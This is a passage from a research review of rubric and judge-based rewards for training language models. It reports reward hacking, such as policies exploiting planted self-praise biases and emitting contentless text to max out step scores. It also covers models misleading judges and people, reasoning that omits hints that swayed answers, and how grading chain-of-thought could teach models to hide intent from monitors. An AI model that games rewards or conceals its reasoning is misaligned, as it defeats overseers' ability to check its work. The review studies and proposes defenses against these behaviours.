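But the measure can show only whether the policy departs from the rubric, so it can't reveal faults in the rubric itself. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept narrowing until the end, even though the judges without rubrics preferred the original policy. The measure may also be less informative for a general rubric like CoRA's, because an instruction to be coherent and grounded may hardly change what the policy writes, which would leave little gap to measure.

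### Which biases a policy discovers

Natural judges have many biases at once, so it is difficult to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

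$$\text{training reward} = \text{judge's score} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}$$

The bonus was 1 if a second judge detected a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular output format, blessing phrases and self-praise. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature on an instruction-following task and a health task, for a total of eight runs. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges.

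They dated the start of hacking to the first training step where the training reward had diverged from the ordinary judge's score and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. To avoid relying on one arbitrary cutoff, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
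| | Output format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| | Blessing phrases | – | Never |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| | Output format | – | Never |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with success during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. If a feature appears in 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones, its odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A value below 1 means that the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses.

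On both tasks, hacking began earlier when the feature had a higher odds ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good work, the ordinary reward makes both more common, so the policy encounters the bonus sooner. This resembles Egashira and colleagues' finding about conditional advantage. The evidence is limited, with three hacked runs per task, but both orderings would be perfect by chance only one time in 36. Features with lower odds ratios also took longer to emerge when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

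They think the policy never exploited two of the biases because the features were very rare on those tasks. A policy can't be rewarded for a feature it never produces, though longer training might have led it to produce both.

Once hacking began, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. Most features spread rapidly within 100 steps, but the output format spread slowly. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced that format correctly 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features.

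The self-praise bias was the slowest to emerge and did the most damage. The model trained with it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for the model trained without a planted bias. The models trained with the other two exploited biases scored 44.4 and 43.2. The self-praise model also scored lowest on the instruction-following test.

CoRA's training runs are short, so its published results can't rule out slower forms of hacking. Each run makes one pass through 200 questions, so it can have at most 200 updates if each update uses at least one new question. In CHERRL, three of the six biases emerged only after step 300, although steps in different experiments aren't equivalent.

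Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and training scores, but not to the ordinary judge's separate score or the planted bias. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a pattern that might explain the rising reward, counts how often the pattern occurs, and narrows down when it began.

The best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six hacked runs. General-purpose coding agents were off by averages of 33 to 70 steps, and two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed hacking in three runs. Because all six runs contained hacking, the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. The planted features also leave visible traces in the text, such as words of self-praise, which an agent can count. A missing step is harder to find because the agent has to know that the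 step should be there.

### When the reward scores the steps

The earlier evidence on wording and process reward models comes from Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model called Skywork as the scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics.

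| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| From the original policy | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy | 0.641 |
| From the trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. In a separate test, rephrasing solutions from an existing collection lowered a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. The trained model therefore seems to have learned wording that the reward model scores especially highly. The other 57% of the gain didn't necessarily come from better reasoning either, since accuracy stayed close to zero during training.

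Training against a second process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, produced an extreme case of incomplete reasoning. The model looks for the first wrong step, and a solution's score is the score of its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the policy was getting the maximum reward with no correct answers. It responded to every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mathematical errors.

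Testing before training did little to predict this weakness. Tiwari and colleagues had also searched for short text sequences that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search succeeded easily against the small Skywork model but failed against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model that this simple response later exploited. *VeriGate* (2026) traces the weakness to training on a reward model's raw score, which a policy can raise with generic patterns that don't make its answers more correct.

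Other experiments have found similar collapses. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with three process reward models and no gold answers. Accuracy started near 53% and fell to 2.2% or lower within 30 to 40 steps in all three runs.

An answer check may not prevent this if the other reward can outweigh it. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), training with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B alone reduced accuracy to 4.3%, as the policy stopped marking its final answers. When a reward for right answers was added, accuracy was still only 4.0%. CoRA should be less vulnerable because its reward always ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

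Scoring steps sometimes works. *ScalePRM* (2025) used a process reward model that writes out its checks before scoring. Training with it produced an average accuracy of 41.13% on three mathematics tests, compared with 38% for training on gold answers and 34.0% for training with a version that scored steps without written checks. CoRA's judge is closer to that weaker version, because its prompt asks for low reasoning effort and no explanation.

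### When stronger judges and people are fooled

A policy may still exploit a judge that reasons more carefully. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which a stronger "gold" judge evaluated policies trained with weaker judges. Policies exploited judges of any size that didn't reason before scoring. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge too, but partly by fooling it. One policy won 89.6% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that also uses a model as the judge.

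Checking one judge with another is therefore less reliable than it looks. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel could miss an error that its members share with the training judge, and so could the three judges that evaluated CoRA.

People can be misled in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues asked people with limited time to judge answers from models trained on human approval. On question-answering and programming tasks, training made the models better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks, and the raters accepted more wrong answers than before.

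Chance also affects whether a policy learns to exploit a weakness in the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that repeated the same training on mathematics problems with ten random seeds. In five runs, the policy collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each of their main conditions only once, so a different seed might have produced more exploitation with the strong judge or less with the weak one.

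## Whether a well-supported rationale shows how the model reached its answer

Even a judge that never made a mistake couldn't tell from a rationale alone how the model chose its answer. Suppose a question asks which of 87, 91, 93 and 97 is prime, and the prompt adds that a professor believes the answer is 97. The model would have picked 91 without that remark, but now it answers 97 and writes that 87 is 3 × 29, 91 is 7 × 13, 93 is 3 × 31, and none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides 97. This rationale is true and complete, so it deserves full marks for support. But if the model chose 97 because of the professor's opinion, the rationale is unfaithful, since it leaves that out.

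Showing the judge the remark still wouldn't reveal whether it affected the model's answer. Testing that requires running the model again without the remark. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their alignment error doesn't fully measure faithfulness.

A support score could even discourage honesty. If the model wrote that it chose 97 because the professor did, a judge would have good reason to give its evidence a low score. If the other seven responses in the group were right and well supported, CoRA's update would strongly discourage that admission. CoRA's exam questions contain no planted remarks, but a policy can also guess or recall an answer, and admitting this would probably lower its score too. Xiong and colleagues don't test whether their training has this effect.

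### Tests with planted hints

The professor's remark comes from a standard test of faithfulness. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used this approach to show that suggesting an answer could sway a model even when its reasoning didn't mention the suggestion.

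Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two models that reason at length before answering. Their main result, as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from 2025 and early 2026 on 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong option, and the model switched to that option in about a third of the runs with written hints. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in these cases showed that the answer depended on the hint. A second method counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor said", as an acknowledgment and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

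| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the phrase-and-panel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
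| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Sonnet's count, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models weren't reliably more faithful.

The two methods disagree most on cases involving the professor's view. If the reasoning mentions that view and then argues for the same option on other grounds, it contains the telltale phrase, but Sonnet may find no sign that the answer depended on the professor. The right count depends on what an acknowledgment has to include. Young didn't check the labels against human ones.

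This also makes it hard to compare studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that the higher score reflects more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgment, and possibly changes to the model itself.

Hints that point to the right answer could be a bigger problem for a support score than hints that point to a wrong one. A judge might find a flaw in the rationale for a wrong answer, but a right answer can have a flawless justification, as 97 does. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

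Rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that a model's rationale shows how it reached its answer. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found this training improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains leveled off. When training led models to exploit hints to earn reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Tests that remove steps

Tests that use hints detect only the influences that researchers plant. Another kind of test changes the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. The effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

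If a model gives the same answer after most of its rationale is deleted, the answer didn't depend on the deleted text. But that text may still have accurately described how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could factor 91 internally and also write out the factorization, and deleting the written version would leave the internal one intact.

Xiong and colleagues cite a method by Tutek and colleagues (2025) that can help with this problem. It makes the model unlearn a reasoning step, then checks whether the model's prediction changes. If the model relies on the fact that 91 is 7 × 13, unlearning that fact should affect its answer even if the fact was never in the text. Removing one fact without damaging others is difficult.

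Xiong and colleagues don't use either kind of test, although the first would take little extra computation in CoRA, because it already measures the probability of each option letter after the rationale. Measuring the probabilities again with the rationale shortened or removed would show how much the rationale changed the policy's choice. For example, if the policy gave its chosen option a probability of 0.93 without a rationale and 0.95 with one, it already strongly favored that option before writing the rationale.

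### Whether to score reasoning at all

The argument for scoring reasoning is that people read it, and checking only the answer does not discourage false explanations. In Jia and colleagues' experiments with image questions, training on answers alone made the model's reasoning contradict its correct answers more often, and adding a judge with checkpoints brought the rate below its starting level. Young also cites Lightman and colleagues (2023), who found that feedback on individual steps worked better than feedback on final answers in mathematics.

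The argument against scoring is that it can make reasoning text less useful to developers, who monitor it for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a task. Monitoring works only if the model writes such plans down. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., 2025) describes reasoning models as a promising opportunity for this oversight. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's warning that training reasoning text to meet specific criteria may improve performance in the short run but doesn't eliminate all misbehavior and can cause a model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against applying strong optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of frontier models.

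Monitoring doesn't require perfect faithfulness. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that reasoning can misdescribe some of what happens inside a model and still be informative about behavior that matters for safety. Young also cites Meek and colleagues, who found that a model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because its reasoning leaves out key factors.

The dispute is partly about whether rewarding clear, well-supported reasoning also removes information that monitors need. CoRA's rubric rewards text that reads like a justification, and admitting to guessing or copying a hint makes a justification look worse. This pressure is less direct than a penalty for mentioning bad intentions, which the rubric doesn't impose, and none of the experiments on CoRA measure how strong it is.

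### What developers say and what has happened

Under OpenAI's early guidelines for frontier reinforcement-learning runs, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The aim is to keep models from learning to evade monitoring. The guidelines, published in September 2026 as *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, describe the safety documentation OpenAI thinks developers should produce before continuing such a run.

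OpenAI also evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed making monitorability the focus of the criteria for passing a first capability threshold, arguing that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

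Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models during training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on the monitorability score.

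Redwood, an AI safety research organization, mostly agrees but calls the evidence only moderately strong, because both measurements could miss a rare effect. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader lowered the score only for those. The grader would then be penalizing 0.1% of 1.5% of responses, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher.) In a very large training run, this might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning.

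OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. Nearly all of them had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, but points out that grading might affect rare admissions of bad intentions differently. Redwood tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the accidental grading suppressed such admissions.

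Anthropic has had similar problems. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, earlier error affected a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 training episodes. Anthropic reports these exposures as errors, so it presumably also means to keep chains of thought hidden from the reward function.

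Even a perfect barrier might not be enough, because training on a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, as Redwood Research notes in its review of OpenAI's investigation. Redwood adds that later models may inherit uninformative reasoning by learning from earlier models' outputs. It considers it very plausible that these effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

### Private reasoning and explanations for users

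The guideline about graders allows a compromise, because many models now write internal reasoning separately from their response. OpenAI, for example, says its GPT-5 reasoning models can produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond to the user. A developer could leave that reasoning unscored and reward only the quality of the explanation in the response.

A model's private reasoning and its final response can differ a lot. In a rough keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their private reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. But the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for an explanation, so a brief response could omit the hint along with the rest of the reasoning.

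CoRA's rationale is closer to an explanation for the user. The prompt asks for a "short chain-of-thought in several steps", numbered and followed immediately by the final answer, and Xiong and colleagues want to improve what users read. But the policy writes this text before it answers, so the text can also serve as working notes. Two of the three policies, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, have no separate private reasoning. For them, CoRA's reward puts pressure on the only reasoning text there is. (Ministral 3 8B is a reasoning model, and Xiong and colleagues don't say whether it reasons privately before writing the numbered steps.)

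Rewarding rationale support in small models that answer exam questions poses little risk to safety monitoring, but applying the same reward to the long private reasoning of a frontier model that can use tools would go against OpenAI's guideline.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) train one model, the *solver*, only to get right answers, and a separate model, the *translator*, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a weaker *verifier* can check them. They also train the translator in a "sneaky" role, in which it writes arguments for wrong answers, to help train the verifier to detect bad arguments.

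They aim to avoid the "legibility tax", the accuracy a model loses when it must be both correct and easy to check. In an earlier experiment by Kirchner and colleagues (2024), a model trained for both reached about 60% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee compared the two approaches using Llama-2-7B, with the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier.

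| System | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the single model may be too favorable, though, because that model had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee suggest this could be another main cause of its low score.

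A reward like CoRA's could score the translator's explanation but not the solver's reasoning. The reward would then put no direct pressure on the text that monitors read, but it wouldn't make the explanation faithful to the solver's process. Kim and Lee use "faithful" to mean only that the translation gives the same answer as the solver, which it did 99.8% of the time. If the solver guessed 97, the translator could supply a complete proof that 97 is prime, and the user wouldn't know that the solver had guessed.

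## Safeguards and how well they have been tested

Researchers have proposed many ways to make a rubric reward harder to exploit but have tested few of them on a policy in training. Of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, only seven used reinforcement learning to test a defense against undeserved credit that a policy can learn to trigger. Each of the seven used one task or a few models. No defense in the survey worked against all three types of error (random, systematic and exploitable).

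### Paying for support only when the answer is right

When all eight answers in a group are wrong, CoRA's update favors the ones with the most convincing rationales. The cause is the term 0.1 max(C − Q, 0), which penalizes confidence above support in every response. Multiplying that term by A limits it to right answers:

$$R = A\big(1 + 0.2T - 0.1\max(C-Q,0)\big) - 0.2(1-A)C$$

A wrong answer now earns −0.2C, however well the judge scores its rationale. If all eight wrong responses have a confidence of 0.95, they all get −0.19 and every advantage is zero. Under the published formula, the more persuasive half got an advantage of +1 and the other half −1.

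GRPO can still exaggerate small differences in confidence. If four of the wrong responses have a C of 0.95 and four have 0.94, their rewards are −0.190 and −0.188, but their advantages are −1 and +1. Giving every wrong answer the same reward would prevent this, but it would no longer penalize confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, and reducing confident mistakes is one of CoRA's aims.

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a full gate on a model that writes programs. A response earns 1 point for the right format and 1 point if its code passes every test. A trained scorer also rates the reasoning from 0 to 1, but under the gate this score counts only if the code passes. Without the gate, a correctly formatted response with failing code and reasoning rated 1 would earn 2 points, the same as one with working code and reasoning rated 0.

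The gate lets the reasoning score have a large weight without letting a wrong answer earn as much reward as a right one. The earlier group had six right answers with sound reasoning, one right answer with Q = 0.5, and one wrong answer. CoRA gave the Q = 0.5 response an advantage of +0.08. Fan and colleagues' formula would give it −0.28 with the same reasoning scores.

The policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, averaged 50.4% on coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training on format and test results, and 58.5% with the gated reasoning score added. These figures come from running the programs, so a lenient judge can't have inflated them. But they measure the combined effect of the reasoning score and the gate, not the effect of the gate alone.

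The gain is encouraging because the scorer was mediocre. On 219 pairs of reasoning processes that people had checked, it picked the sounder one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A gate may make such a scorer safe enough to use, but it can't correct the mistakes the scorer makes when the answer is right.

*VeriGate* uses the opposite gate. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses only the answer check. When every answer is wrong, it uses a process reward model to score the individual steps instead.

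| Group | CoRA | Fan and colleagues' gate | *VeriGate*'s gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Support and confidence decide | Reasoning score decides | No update |
| Mixed | Answer check dominates, with small adjustments | Answer check separates right from wrong, and the reasoning score ranks the right ones | Answer check alone decides |
| All wrong | Support and confidence decide | No update, unless formats differ | Step scores decide |

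The case for learning from all-wrong groups is that they are common, and a model trained with a strict correctness gate learns nothing about reasoning from them. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had no right answer in its group for 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a competition dataset. After one pass through the data, the figure was still 39.9%.

When every response in a group is wrong, the method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, much as *Grad2Reward* does with tokens. It then compares each total with the group's average. One risk is that these totals grow with the number of steps. If step scores are never negative, adding harmless steps raises the credit for every earlier step.

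The table gives simple averages of the published accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| One combined step score per response, no answer check | 10.0% |
| Combined step score, in all-wrong groups only | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, no answer check | 21.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, in all-wrong groups only (the full method) | 27.8% |

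The gate prevented a collapse, but the versions without it also had no answer check, so the comparison shows the value of that check as much as that of the gate. The abstract reports a gain of "about 20%", which matches the average relative gain across benchmarks. The gain over answer-only training is 3.0 percentage points. For the 7-billion-parameter model it is 1.6 points, part of which comes from solving one more of the 30 AIME problems.

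This gate is a limited safeguard against incomplete reasoning because it never scores the reasoning behind right answers, which is where the judge matters most for CoRA. Fan and colleagues' gate is better suited to that purpose, but it gives no credit for progress on problems the policy can't yet solve.

### Letting an essential criterion veto the score

In a weighted sum, high scores on some criteria can hide a critical failure on another. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) label each criterion as essential or additional when training a model to answer questions about images. The reward is 0 if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or earns only partial credit on two or more essential criteria. Otherwise, it is the weighted sum.

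If CoRA treated inference coherence and the answer bridge as essential, the argument from five values of n² + n + 41 would score 0 instead of 0.85 when the judge gave it no marks for coherence. With half marks for coherence and full marks elsewhere, it would still score 0.925, because the rule allows one partial failure. With half marks for both coherence and the answer bridge, its score would fall from 0.83 to 0.

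The veto can also make training discourage a response with the right answer that it would otherwise encourage. In the group with one weakly supported right answer, a veto that lowers that response's Q to 0 reduces its advantage from +0.08 to −0.17.

However, a veto makes wrong rejections more harmful. By the earlier estimate, GPT-OSS-20B rejected about 15% of the medical criteria that responses met. With three essential criteria and independent errors, it would veto about 39% of the responses that met all three (1 − 0.85³). This would slow learning, but the policies in Egashira and colleagues' experiments recovered more easily from wrong rejections than from wrong credits. A veto is therefore still reasonable for a reward that aims to discourage gaps.

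Yu and colleagues' version has the side effect that it can veto a response over a tiny difference in score. Before applying the veto, it stretches the scores on each criterion within a group so that small differences affect the ranking. If every response passes a criterion, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. A response that scores 0.98 on two essential criteria, in a group where all the others score 1, then counts as a partial failure on both and receives no reward.

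Their training runs include the veto, but they compare the complete method with answer-only training. The veto's own contribution is therefore unknown.

### Rewriting the criteria

Almost a third of the wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues classified went to responses that met only part of a compound requirement. A rubric writer can split "advises rest and lists warning signs" into two criteria, so the judge has to check for the warning signs separately.

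Splitting also changes what an accurate judge would award. Advice to rest earns nothing under the compound criterion but half the points after the split. If a good answer needs both parts, the rubric should make both essential, or splitting will bring back the problem of averaging.

CoRA could also target omissions directly, with criteria that check whether the rationale gives a reason to prefer the chosen option over each alternative and whether it supports any general claim with more than examples. The argument from five values fails both tests. Criteria for errors and irrelevant material would help balance these, because a rubric that mainly rewards inclusion can encourage long answers with more false claims.

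The evidence for rewriting criteria is indirect, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain their policies with revised rubrics. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test but trained better policies. They also cite an experiment in which training scores fell gradually when rubrics were incomplete but dropped from 23.4 to 2.9 when the criteria were negated. So a missing criterion may do limited harm, but one that the judge applies backwards could be disastrous. Judges are particularly at risk of doing this with criteria about faults, where "yes" may mean either that the response has the fault or that it passes.

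### Replacing judgment with checks

Yu and colleagues reduce the judge's role by having a program check criteria that concern a definite value, such as a time or a position in an image. A language model extracts the value from the response, and the program compares it with the target. The extracting model doesn't see the target, so it can't copy the right value by mistake. A judge assesses the remaining criteria using a written reference. Neither model sees the image, because a model that could work out the answer from the image might credit a response that never gives it.

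The program must check something that appears in the response, so the rubric writer can't get around this division by turning a judgment into a yes-or-no value for the program to confirm. About 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data met this requirement.

This approach could have caught the error in the earlier sodium bicarbonate example. A model could extract the dose recommended for the first four hours, and a program could compare it with 150 mEq. A response that stopped at 780 would fail, even though its arithmetic was correct. But the rubric writer needs a reference answer to set that target. Without one, a program could only check the calculations, so the five values of n² + n + 41 would all pass.

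Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three public datasets and averaged its scores over 15 benchmarks. The untrained model scored 73.5. Answer-only training raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the training dataset, and the full method raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. For both methods, they reported the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, which somewhat inflates all the trained scores. On many benchmarks, answer-only training improved scores early, but they then leveled off or declined, while the full method usually held its gains for longer.

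They also tested the judge on 1,000 deliberately bad responses, 250 of each type. The table shows how often the judge scored criteria correctly on ordinary responses and how often it wrongly credited the bad ones.

| Setting | Correct on ordinary responses | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
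| Judge sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Unlimited exposure, including targets | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program to check values | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The four settings perform almost the same on ordinary responses, where the version without a checking program does slightly better than the full method. The weaknesses appear only on bad responses. Some of the gaps are small for a sample of this size, and Yu and colleagues call the effect of removing the checks modest, but they argue that it still matters because training can reinforce a mistake many times.

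The advantage of checking criteria with a program is clearest for plausible wrong responses. Under the full method, these responses wrongly received credit on 3.2% of the criteria that a program checked and 8.7% of those that a judge scored. The third row also offers some support for hiding the correct answer from CoRA's judge, though the comparison is imperfect because it mostly concerns extracting values rather than judging support.

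### Testing whether the reasoning helps another model

Instead of relying only on how good reasoning looks, a reward can measure what the reasoning accomplishes. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, the policy writes a plan and a frozen copy of a model from the same family, the *executor*, uses it to produce the answer or program. The *uplift*, u, is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its rate without it, each measured over several attempts. The reward is

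$$0.5 \times \text{success} + 0.5 \times \text{quality} \times u$$

where quality is a rubric score from 0 to 1. If the executor succeeds on 75% of attempts with a plan and 25% without it, u is 0.5, and a quality score of 0.8 adds 0.2 to the reward. If a plan makes the executor worse, higher quality increases the penalty. With u at −0.5, a polished plan that scores 0.9 loses 0.225, while a poor one that scores 0.3 loses 0.075. A convincing but misleading argument therefore costs the policy more than an obviously weak one.

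The quality score comes from a reward model trained on deliberately damaged reasoning. Its training set contains 6,000 problems, half in mathematics and half in programming. Each has one good line of reasoning and several versions with a planted flaw, such as a dropped case, an unsupported jump or a missing edge case. The reward model learns to score each version against a rubric and to rank versions of the same solution. It is therefore trained directly on omissions, unlike an ordinary prompted judge.

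The table compares training on the executor's success alone with training on the full reward. Each figure is an average over three runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Programming, success only → full reward | Mathematics, success only → full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.28% → 54.89% | 64.72% → 69.23% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.49% → 34.45% | 22.13% → 23.82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.88% → 68.32% | 71.50% → 72.34% |

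The gains are modest but appear for every model in both subjects. The scores come from program tests and gold answers. The comparison adds quality and uplift together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

A plan can be useful to an executor but incomplete for a reader, because the executor may fill in a missing step itself. The plan still gets full credit for the improvement. On problems the executor always solves without help, u can't be positive, so the rubric score can't earn a bonus. A plan can also raise the success rate simply by stating the answer, and the programming rubric penalizes this leakage. CoRA would need to remove the committed answer from each rationale before running such a test.

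### Training and checking the judge

Developers can train a judge on the mistakes that policies exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that fine-tuned a judge to reject short text sequences known to fool it. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrong credits fell from 655 to 42, and the defense prevented all eight collapses that such credits had caused on two datasets. But a new search found other sequences that fooled the improved judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

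An opponent can search for a verifier's weaknesses throughout training, as Kim and Lee's sneaky translator does. In the second round, the translator needed more steps to find arguments that worked, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. But the verifier learns from whether answers are right, so this training doesn't directly teach it to reject gaps in the reasoning behind right answers.

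*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier for a stricter task: scoring mathematical proofs for completeness and rigor and describing any problems it finds. A second check, called *meta-verification*, assesses whether those problems are real. Without it, a verifier could correctly give a flawed proof a low score but invent the reason. For the argument from five values, it might report a nonexistent arithmetic error and omit the unsupported generalization to all numbers.

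The model that writes the proofs also learns to check them for problems and fix any it finds before submitting them. As the proofs get harder, the method spends more computation on verification and uses the results as new training labels, without human annotators.

Meta-verification mainly reduces false alarms. If the verifier overlooks a gap and writes no criticism, the second check has nothing to examine. Meta-verification may still help indirectly, because developers can make a verifier stricter if a second check filters out the flaws it invents. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong results on competition mathematics, but these reflect the whole system, not meta-verification alone. CoRA couldn't add this safeguard without changing its judge, which returns only a value for each axis and no criticism to check.

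Occasional access to a reliable checker offers limited protection. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with an accurate one on some training steps. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the accurate checker on every tenth step turned a plateau into slower learning, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded. Occasional human review of a few rationales would probably not correct for a judge that makes the same mistake on all the other steps.

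### Questioning the rationale

A verifier's questions can also help a user decide which answers to trust. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a method in which one model gives an answer and breaks its argument into three to five claims. A second model, the verifier, can accept the argument, reject it or challenge the claim it finds weakest, for up to 12 turns. An answer counts as high-confidence if the verifier accepts it and the first model has never changed it.

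On GPQA Diamond, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and Claude Haiku 4.5 checking, 77% of answers qualified, and 84.2% of those were right. Accuracy on the rest was about 30 points lower, which implies an overall accuracy of about 77%. The questioning therefore raised accuracy by about 7 points for a user willing to leave 23% of the questions unanswered. With a stricter pair, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, 97.6% of the qualifying answers were right, but only 43% of answers qualified, and many of the others were also right.

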